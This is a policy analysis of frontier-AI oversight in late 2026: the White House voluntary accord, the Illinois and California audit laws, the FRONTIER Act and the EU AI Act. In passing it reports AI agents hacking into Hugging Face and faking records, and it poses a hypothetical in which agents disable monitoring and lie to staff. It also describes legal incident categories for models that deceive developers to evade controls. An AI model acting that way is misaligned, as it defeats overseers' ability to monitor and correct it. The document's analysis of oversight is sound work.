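People usually worry that FINRA is too lenient with its members. Sacks and other critics of an AI regulator add that such a body could be hard on everyone else. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control of its regulator. Large firms may then welcome a costly rule because it costs their smaller competitors more.

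If preparing a model for review cost $2 million, a lab with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.01% of it, but a startup with $20 million would spend 10%. Waiting for the result could hurt the startup more than the expense, since it may have only one product and enough money for a few months. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that lobby for new regulations while seeking exemptions from competition law. He has also warned that companies could use safety concerns to build a "moat" around their businesses, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

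Hassabis tries to avoid this by exempting every model below the frontier. That answers much of the objection, because a company that can afford to train a frontier model can almost certainly afford $2 million to have it examined. But the body would decide where the frontier begins. If it set the line too low, or failed to raise it as ordinary models improved, the rules would cover companies that pose little danger. The rules would also first apply to a newcomer just as it became a serious competitor to the firms paying for the body.

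Established labs could also shape the requirements to suit their own businesses. For example, a company that keeps its models on its own computers could easily meet a rule that developers must be able to withdraw a flawed model within a day, but a company that lets people download its models could not. There might be a good safety reason for such a rule, since a dangerous open model is harder to deal with, but it would also benefit Anthropic and OpenAI commercially because they sell access to closed models. The safety and commercial motives would be very hard to tell apart, which is a reason to keep both kinds of company from having the deciding votes.

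The slowdown that Hassabis mentions is a harder case of the same difficulty. Competition law normally treats an agreement between competitors to hold back their products as a conspiracy against customers. Amodei has asked for labs to be allowed to coordinate a slower pace, and a body under government supervision might be a lawful way to do it. If models are becoming dangerous faster than anyone can make them safe, customers would be better off with the delay. But the delay would also protect the leading companies' position, so someone else would have to decide when a slowdown was necessary and when it should end.

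## The White House accord of September 2026

President Trump invited the heads of the largest AI companies to the White House on 29 September 2026, five days after Clegg had said in Amsterdam that voluntary self-regulation would not work, instead of setting up a standards body. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise to monitor their models and have outsiders review the monitoring. Trump ordered the government that day to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as one page of text and a page of signatures.

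Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had signed White House promises in 2023.

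### What the companies agreed to

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. Each company promised four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop them from hacking or getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
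2. An internal team with the power to check that these controls work and that problems get fixed.
3. Work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The company makes nearly every appointment and receives nearly every report:

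| | Who appoints it | Who pays | Who receives its reports | What the public will see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The company | The company | The board committee | A plan for some of them, due by 31 December |
| Internal team | The company | The company | The board committee | Nothing promised |
| External auditor | The company | The company, unless the auditor refuses payment | The board committee | Nothing promised |
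| Board committee | The company | The company | Nobody named | Nothing promised |

Companies listed on American stock exchanges have a similar structure for their accounts, with internal controls, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee of directors. But since 2002 US law has required the audit committee, rather than managers, to hire the accounting firm and set its fee, and a separate public body inspects the accountants. The accord has neither protection, so an AI company's managers could choose the auditor themselves and tell the committee afterwards.

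The phrase "operating as intended" also lets the company set much of the standard, because the company decides what it intends. For example, OpenAI's automated monitors did not cover the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. An auditor who checked only whether the monitors worked where OpenAI had switched them on could have passed the company, but one who checked whether OpenAI had stopped its models from hacking other companies would have had to fail it. The accord's wording supports either audit, so the contract between the company and its auditor will probably determine which one is done.

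The accord has one clear advantage over government testing before release. The companies promised to monitor their models "during training and deployment", so the checks should cover models that a lab uses only internally and begin months before a launch.

The board committee is harder to judge. "Independent" directors are usually people who do not work for the company or do much business with it. That independence has some value, but Zuckerberg can replace Meta's directors if they displease him. The committee must ensure that the company fixes problems, but the accord gives it no explicit power to delay a release. Nobody has to tell the government if the company and its auditor disagree, whereas the auditor that Meta accepted in its settlement with the states can take such a disagreement to the attorneys general.

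### "Morally binding"

Trump told reporters the accord was "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". He also said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and that the companies "understand that they have to self-police", according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*.

Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any way to enforce the promises. A company that never hired an auditor would have broken its word to the president, but it would not owe a fine or lose the right to release a model. The administration has other ways to hurt a lab. In June, export controls took two of Anthropic's products off the market. But there is no sign that officials have threatened anything similar over the accord, and the president praises self-policing, so he is unlikely to punish a lab because its auditor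 was too lenient.

Two signatories, Zuckerberg and Amodei, called the accord "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). They probably had different next steps in mind. Zuckerberg, speaking after the meeting, was talking about standards for the whole industry, whereas Amodei has since outlined legislation. David Sacks, who had argued against a regulator, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done.

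The accord's signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but only "over time", as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Until then, the signatories will meet regularly to write the standards themselves. The firm warns that these meetings could cause them trouble under competition law, because plaintiffs have already sued over the labs' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

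Trump also talked about a ten-person committee to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He did not name any members or explain how it would work. On 4 October he announced a task force led by four government officials, and following up on the accord became part of its work.

### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies, with Musk's SpaceX listed in place of xAI. CNA quotes the White House's statement on what they agreed:

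| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed its internal team and hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced how it will introduce controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum internal standards for its controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of its board committee to review whether it is complying with the accord |

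The companies say only that they "will aim" to hold the board meetings on time. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes the statement at greater length. According to that quotation, the controls should cover "critical areas, including cybersecurity and biosecurity". There is no complete list of the critical areas.

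These deadlines are an improvement, because it is much easier to catch someone breaking a promise that has a date. But Faisal (2026) observes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that they set no date for finishing an audit or for having all the controls in place. A company could therefore meet all four deadlines without having been audited.

The order is also odd, because a company has to hire its auditor a month before it has to adopt the standards that the auditor will presumably apply. The reason may be harmless, since an experienced auditor could help a company write better standards, but that auditor would then be judging its own work. Members of the company's own board will review whether it has kept its promises under the accord, so the company will still be assessing itself.

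None of the six companies appears to have publicly named an auditor under the accord by 6 December, when *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported on the deadlines. METR is an obvious candidate for Anthropic and would fit the words "auditor or evaluator". Its terms as an embedded evaluator already go further than the accord requires, so the accord may change little at Anthropic. It could matter more at xAI, which did not sign the 2023 promises, or at Nvidia.

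### Who counts as an auditor?

The main criticism of the accord is that it does not define what an auditor must examine or who is qualified to do it. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that the companies did not agree on a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. Two labs could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and their customers would not know which audit to trust.

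Desai gives the example of an evaluator who agrees to look at only a few things, tests them and writes a favourable report. Every sentence of the report could be true, but customers might take it as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai would be even more suspicious if the evaluator had helped to design the controls, and the order of the December deadlines makes that more likely.

The article discloses that Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells such audits. Schellman would probably win more business if the companies adopted Desai's proposals, which include minimum qualifications for auditors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and an independent review of each auditor's work. Strict rules on qualifications could also exclude research groups such as METR, which know a lot about AI models but are not accredited audit firms. Desai does not ask to exclude them, and accepts that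 technical evaluators and professional auditors each have skills the other lacks.

The criticism is right, whoever profits from it, but Desai's remedy is incomplete. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships with the labs, but would still let the labs choose their auditors. The factory audits in Gujarat showed that qualifications and rules do not reliably keep auditors honest while the company under examination chooses them. Ending that choice is the change with the best evidence behind it, though it is not surprising that Desai, who heads an audit firm, does not propose it.

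### Speed and expertise

The best argument for the accord is that the companies signed it 17 days after Amodei called for a slowdown, while Congress had been deadlocked for years. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House report on AI, according to Duball. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring says includes many of the accord's principles, but the companies can hire auditors without waiting for it to pass.

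This is a fair point, although it was mostly the signing that was fast. The first deadline falls 93 days after the ceremony, and the first finished audit could come much later. A voluntary accord also makes a law less urgent, because a politician who would rather not regulate the labs can point to their promises and say that the problem is already being dealt with.

Trump himself argued that "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. This is partly true, since a lab's staff know its systems best and can watch them all year. But METR's researchers corrected OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack once OpenAI gave them the records. And if the models were too complex for outsiders to assess, the external auditor that Trump had just endorsed would be pointless.

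Critics such as Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, want much tougher measures. He told NPR that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between labs would reduce the dangers. The accord might help with liability, even though it contains no penalties.

### Could a court hold the labs to it?

When someone sues a company for negligence, the court asks whether the company took reasonable care, meaning the care a sensible company would have taken in its place. Nobody knows exactly what reasonable care means for a frontier lab. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because it is unclear which laws apply. The accord could help courts set the standard, because the labs' own leaders have put in writing which precautions they consider necessary.

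Suppose that in 2027 an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the lab that built it. The hospital's lawyers discover that the lab never had its controls audited. The lab would struggle to argue that nobody audits such things, because its chief executive has signed a page calling these audits "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone". If the lab had not signed, the hospital could still argue that six of the industry's most important companies thought the precaution necessary.

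A lab that followed the accord could still lose in court. American courts treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care, but they can find the whole industry careless. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though most other tugs did not carry radios.

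The audits would also create evidence. If an auditor warns the board committee about a weak control and the company does nothing, a court can probably obtain the report, and the directors cannot claim that nobody told them. By contrast, the public learned of the warnings emailed to OpenAI's executives only because someone showed them to a newspaper. But a company that expects its audit to appear in court has a reason to ask for a narrow one.

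This partly answers the complaint that the accord lacks enforcement. But courts act after the damage is done, and a lab's lawyers could dispute the meaning of a word like "robust". The hospital would also have to prove that an audit would have prevented the break-in. The accord is unlikely to help much in the class action over the Hugging Face breach, because the breach happened more than two months before the accord was signed.

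### What happened to the 2023 promises

Labs have made promises at the White House before. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined in 2024. They promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities, to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), and to report publicly on what their models could do.

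Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met them. The average score was 53%. Five of the 2026 signatories were among the companies they scored:

| Company | Share of the 30 items met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
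| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Meta | 67% |
| Nvidia | 50% |

These five average 71%, which is respectable for promises without penalties. They did worse on some of the items that matter most for safety. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on protecting their model weights. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller AI company, met the criterion for empowering a trust and safety team, which resembles the internal team in the new accord.

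The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, none of the commitments required companies to publish evidence, and a lab has good reason not to describe its security in detail. The commitments were also so vague that the two people scoring each item initially disagreed on about a quarter of the items. Some of the companies would have done much of what they promised anyway, so a high score does not show that the promise changed anything.

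It was also unclear whether the promises would outlast Biden's presidency. After Trump won the 2024 election, journalists asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their commitments. Only some said explicitly that they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*.

Wang and colleagues thought the biggest flaw was that nobody had arranged to monitor the companies or report their progress to the public. They recommended that future commitments be precise, suit the companies making them and allow the public to verify them, for example through a progress report after six months. The 2026 accord is better suited to its signatories and adds an outside auditor and some deadlines, but it is no more precise than its predecessor and still provides no public report.

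### Was Clegg wrong?

In the short run, the accord counts against Clegg. He expected public anger to force the labs to accept baseline standards that apply to everybody. The public was angry, and the summer's incidents made it angrier. The White House had already drafted an order for a regulator, but it then chose a one-page set of promises that covers six companies and lets them write the standards. Clegg may have underestimated how easily a government can respond to alarm while still letting the labs assess themselves.

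However, Clegg's forecast was about the next 10 or 20 years, and the accord partly helps his case. In it, six companies, including one whose chief executive had told Trump that he opposed a national regulator, conceded in writing that a lab's own checks are not enough. They will find it awkward to oppose a law that requires the audits they have called critical. If Congress eventually passes such a law, the accord will look like an early step towards what Clegg predicted.

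Clegg also said voluntary arrangements would not work. There is no evidence on that yet because no auditor has reported. The 2023 record suggests that the best-known labs will do most of what they promised and others about half. Even that will be hard to check from outside, since the auditors' reports will go to the companies' boards.

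## State laws on outside audits in the United States

On 6 July 2026, eleven weeks before Clegg spoke in Amsterdam, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the first American law to require an annual outside audit of the largest AI developers. States had previously asked labs only to publish their own assessments. Illinois will make labs publish their auditors' reports, whereas the White House accord sends the auditor's report to the company's own board. California followed in September with two laws about the auditors.

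### California and New York: publish your own assessment

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Most of its requirements apply only to those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must also publish a report summarising the risks they tested for and the results. A system card can serve as this report. The report must describe how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require developers to use any. The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage.

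A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Members of the public can report incidents too, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025). The law protects employees who disclose serious dangers, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

Under SB 53, a lab that violates its own published framework breaks the law, whereas before it risked only embarrassment. But the lab still writes the framework, runs the tests and describes the results, and the attorney general will often learn of a violation only if an employee discloses it.

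New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles SB 53, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. New York initially passed a rule similar to Illinois's audit rule, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), but the final law does not include it. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that neither New York nor California requires an annual outside audit.

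### What Illinois requires

Illinois's law, SB 315, uses the same two thresholds, so it should cover the same companies. Starting on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first crosses the thresholds if that is later, a company must hire a third party every year to check whether it is complying.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets some terms for outside audits. Neither the lab nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The lab may pay the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have access to technical experts in frontier model safety, and the lab must show it everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the documents it has published. The lab may require the auditor to read the unredacted versions on the lab's premises and take no notes.

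The lab still chooses the auditor, and the state does not approve auditors or limit how long one can serve the same client. The law does not define "financial interest," so it is unclear whether a firm that sells consulting services to a lab could also audit it. The ban on fees that depend on the result prevents the most blatant pressure, but a lab can still rehire a lenient auditor and drop a strict one. This gives auditors a reason to be lenient, the same incentive that led to the false readings in Gujarat.

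The auditor has to report whether the lab "has substantially complied" with one section of the act, describe any material departures and assess the lab's internal controls. That section requires the lab to publish and follow a framework, so the auditor will mostly be measuring the lab against its own promises. But the section also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well the lab is following its framework. In August, Anthropic told the public that its research had not yet sped up by a factor of 2, while telling METR privately that it plausibly had. An outside auditor under the Illinois act could ask whether that was misleading, though Anthropic might well pass because the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

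Incident reporting is in a different section of the law, so the auditor does not have to check whether the lab has reported its incidents. This looks like an oversight, since a lab that hid an incident could still get a clean audit.

Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the lab must publish it with a summary and send a copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The lab can first redact whatever it needs to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the material itself. The state's copy has the same redactions, so the law doesn't provide for anyone to check whether they were justified.

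Anthropic used a similar power to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, found the same weakness in a federal plan that OpenAI proposed, and suggested two remedies that would also suit Illinois. Labs could file an unredacted copy with a regulator in confidence, and someone could be appointed to settle disputes over redactions.

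Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A lab with revenue of $20 billion a year earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. A thorough audit could cost more than the fine for not having one, so the law relies heavily on labs' reluctance to be seen breaking it.

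### California's two laws on auditors

Illinois requires audits but does little to establish who is fit to do them. California largely leaves audits optional but does more to establish who is fit to carry them out. Its two new laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, date from 9 September 2026 and give that job to the state's Government Operations Agency.

AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law. Registration looks easy. According to the full text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor supplies its contact details, its certifications, an account of its methods and a description of up to 500 words. The agency does not test auditors' competence, and it must state prominently that registration is not an endorsement. However, it can investigate complaints and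 remove auditors from the register.

The rules on conflicts of interest are more demanding than Illinois's:

- An auditor must refuse the work if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee does not count as such a tie.
- It cannot audit controls that it designed or operated.
- It cannot assign anyone who worked for the company on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months.
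- Nobody working on the audit may seek or accept a job with the company until it is over.

The White House accord has no equivalent of the second rule. An earlier draft of the last rule barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but under the final law they can apply the day after finishing. Frontier labs are among the most attractive employers in the field, so an auditor who hopes to work at one has a reason to be lenient. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead of these.

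A registered auditor must also list what it could not assess and any important gaps in its access. METR did this voluntarily in its study of Anthropic, and making it compulsory is a good idea. But the auditor gives its report to the company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

SB 813 creates a higher status, the "independent verification organisation", for auditors who have shown they can assess the risks of an AI model. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria, with help from working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These organisations may charge the labs market rates, but again not a fee that depends on the result, and no company has to use one.

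If a company volunteers for an audit to the agency's standards and someone later sues it over harm from its model, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The bill originally offered developers more. The spring 2025 version would have given them immunity from civil claims over certified models, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains. A later version instead had courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the victim could prove otherwise, but legislators dropped that too.

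They were probably right, because if a certificate protected a lab from a billion-dollar lawsuit, a lenient certifier would be worth a lot of money to the lab, and certifiers would know this. Under the final wording, a court can consider how good the audit was, but labs have less reason to volunteer for one.

### What a lab would owe in late 2027

Suppose a private company had revenue of $2 billion in 2026 and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 calculations, so it is above both thresholds everywhere. It releases the model on 1 November 2027. At 9am on 10 November it learns that agents in ordinary use have been disabling its monitoring and lying to its staff about doing so, in a way that clearly makes a catastrophe more likely.

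| When | What the lab hands over | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| By 1 November | Report on the new model, its risks and any outside evaluators | The public |
| By 9am on 13 November | Short description of the incident | New York; Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general |
| By 25 November | Short description of the incident | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Every three months, unless it arranges another schedule | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally | The emergency agencies of California and Illinois |
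| Once a year | Names of anyone owning 5% or more of the company, contact details and a fee | Illinois's emergency agency |
| No date in 2027 | An outside audit | Nobody |

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the annual filing and whistleblower rules start in 2027, and the framework and audit requirements start in 2028. The act sets no separate start date for incident reports, model reports or summaries on internal use, so these presumably start in 2027 too.

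The lab must also give its safety staff a way to raise concerns anonymously. Under the bill as the Illinois Senate passed it, an employee who uses this channel gets a monthly update on the investigation, and directors see the complaints every quarter. If such a rule had applied to OpenAI in spring 2026 and the employees had used the channel, its board would probably have heard about the warnings on monitoring.

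The lab has to hire its first auditor in 2028, but Illinois sets no deadline for finishing the audit. If the auditor reports on 1 October, the public will see a redacted version by 31 October, almost a year after the incident. The auditor will not have come from California's register, because it does not have to open until 2029.

The incident in the example is unusually clear. Illinois recognises four kinds of incident, and three of them require a death, an injury or an actual catastrophe. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

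OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without injuring anyone, so only the fourth kind could apply. METR's researchers found that the agents had faked some records, and the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. These two facts make a fairly good case that a law like this would have required a report. The case is much weaker for the message board and the unauthorised internet access in May.

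### Fifty regimes

Technology companies object that they may have to follow different rules in every state. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is the trade group that makes this case most often. It counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who runs the group, told a Washington panel on 1 December that conflicting rules burden small businesses most.

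This complaint is reasonable about AI law in general, but weak about frontier audits. The small businesses that Schruers worries about have far less than $500 million in revenue, and his main example of a conflict was age verification, which these laws do not cover. California, New York and Illinois have copied one another closely enough that Davis Wright Tremaine thinks they have created a national standard in practice. One set of documents should satisfy most of the three states' requirements. Lawmakers estimate that these states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), so a lab can hardly avoid them.

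The objection could become stronger. States already set different deadlines for reporting incidents, and more states may act now that Democrats have won six more governorships. If ten states each required a separate audit with its own scope, labs would have good reason to complain. Illinois has addressed part of this problem in advance by letting developers comply with a federal law instead of its own if the state judges the federal law at least as strict, but it doesn't allow this for other states' laws.

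### Too few auditors, and nothing to audit against

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature", arguing that the field has no objective standards for judging auditors. Its witness said a register without standards would lead to questionable audits and breed distrust, according to a meeting summary by Citizen Portal. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, replied that business could not work without audited accounts and called the register "a good first step".

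The main difficulty is finding auditors who understand frontier models and do not depend on the labs for past, present or future income. The number needed is small. Khan puts the number of frontier labs at about five, and even if ten companies crossed the thresholds and each needed six people for three months, the country would need the equivalent of 15 full-time auditors. The six companies in the White House accord are supposed to hire auditors by 31 December, so they will be competing for the same people. Khan suggests that, with so few labs to examine, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private market built from nothing. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can recruit such assessors.

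The better objection is that AI audits lack standards. Schruers asked what an audit would measure, and proposed borrowing standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Under Illinois's law, auditors would mostly check whether the lab has done what it promised.

Critics who think the laws are too weak start from the same fact, that auditors check companies against rules the companies wrote themselves. Khan makes this point about OpenAI's proposal, and NYU Stern similarly describes Illinois's audits as checking whether companies comply "with their own standards". Two labs could both receive clean reports even if one had promised to stop training a model at the first sign of danger and the other had promised only to hold a meeting. A lab worried about its audit could even make its framework vaguer, as long as it published the change with a justification.

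The law puts some limits on how labs write their frameworks. Each framework must cover ten topics, including how the lab sets its thresholds, how it decides to release a model and how it handles the risks of using models internally. All the frameworks will be public, so anyone can compare one lab's promise to stop with another's promise to meet. But no state official can reject a framework for being too weak, and a bad audit does not delay a release.

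### The FRONTIER Act

A bill before Congress would go further on this point. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act in the House on 23 July 2026. It would license competing verification organisations and hold them and the labs to one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unsound, according to Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has long promoted this model and welcomes the bill. The meaning of "adequate" is open to dispute, but a lab would not be able to define it alone.

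The bill would also let the government restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which none of the state laws discussed here does. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, ten times Illinois's maximum for a first offence, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Such orders would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on those grounds, so the bill would also limit improvised interventions. Fathom wants the government to be able to act before a catastrophe is imminent.

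The bill's most disputed part is pre-emption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The bill grew out of a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, which required audits every six months and put a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its pre-emption made it worse than nothing as written.

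Khan worries about the timing of OpenAI's plan, which would also adopt the states' rules and then override them. Congress can override state laws in a day, but developing tests and training assessors takes years. If the override comes before the tests and assessors are ready, the labs will have no working outside check. A simple remedy would be to keep each state duty in force until its federal replacement is operating.

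On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. The full text is not yet public. This "floor" would address much of the criticism, but someone will have to decide which laws count as more protective. For example, if the federal law required auditors to have a licence but let them report in private, and Illinois's required no licence but made them publish their reports, neither law would be clearly stricter.

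### Attempts to override the states

The Trump administration has tried to get rid of state AI laws without an act of Congress. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, the president signed Executive Order 14365, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones.

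In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that laws like Colorado's AI Act are invalid where they conflict with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law either. But a state can yield to pressure, as Colorado did in May when it replaced its act with a weaker one before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department.

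As of early December 2026, SB 53 is in force, and New York's and Illinois's laws are due to take effect on 1 January. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a floor vote on the FRONTIER Act in December. The bill has not become law, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless its sponsors reintroduce it.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. These majorities make a sweeping override of state laws less likely. They are too small to overcome a presidential veto, which takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate, so a strong federal audit law would need either Trump's signature or the votes of many Republicans.

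Nobody on the 1 December panel predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year. Illinois will start requiring audits in thirteen months. Panellist Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, plans to reintroduce a bill requiring labs to publish safety protocols and report incidents. He said Utah's lawmakers are also considering mandatory audits and trying to work out how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

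## The EU AI Act and its rule on independent evaluators

The European Union already has a binding law on frontier models, the AI Act. Clegg called it a "dog's dinner", British slang for a mess, in the same Amsterdam talk in which he demanded common standards. According to Constantin, he complained that the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had proposed the Act before ChatGPT existed, and that when generative AI took off, lawmakers added to the bill instead of asking whether they needed a different law. "It was like sort of building a plane while it's flying," he said. He also thought the Act could put European AI companies at a significant disadvantage.

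Clegg knows how the EU makes laws, because he worked for the Commission for five years and sat in the European Parliament for another five. He says he warned members of the Parliament about the bill when he was working for Meta, whose models the bill's new parts would cover.

### Did lawmakers build the plane in flight?

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposed the AI Act |
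| November 2022 | OpenAI released ChatGPT |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agreed on a text with rules for general-purpose models |
| August 2024 | The Act entered into force |
| August 2025 | Developers' duties for general-purpose models began |
| August 2026 | The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties |

Clegg has the order of events right. The original bill sorted AI by its use, with strict rules for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. That approach suits a product with one purpose much better than a model that can write essays, code and medical advice. National governments had started discussing general-purpose AI in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT, but negotiators added the special rules for the most capable models in 2023.

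The rules for general-purpose models were added late, but they can still be good rules. They form their own chapter, with their own enforcer, and took effect on schedule, while lawmakers have had to postpone much of the original bill. The AI Omnibus, a package of simplifying amendments, delayed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that industry finds the EU's wider simplification drive too slow, while digital rights groups think it goes too far.

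Starting again would also have taken time. The Act took 40 months to go from proposal to law, and another 24 months passed before the Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models. At that pace, a new bill proposed in January 2023 would have been enforceable in about May 2028. The best version of Clegg's complaint is that a shorter bill covering only frontier models might have passed faster and been easier to understand.

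### What the Act requires of the most capable models

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. Systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The threshold is a tenth of that in the American state laws, so the Act covers more models.

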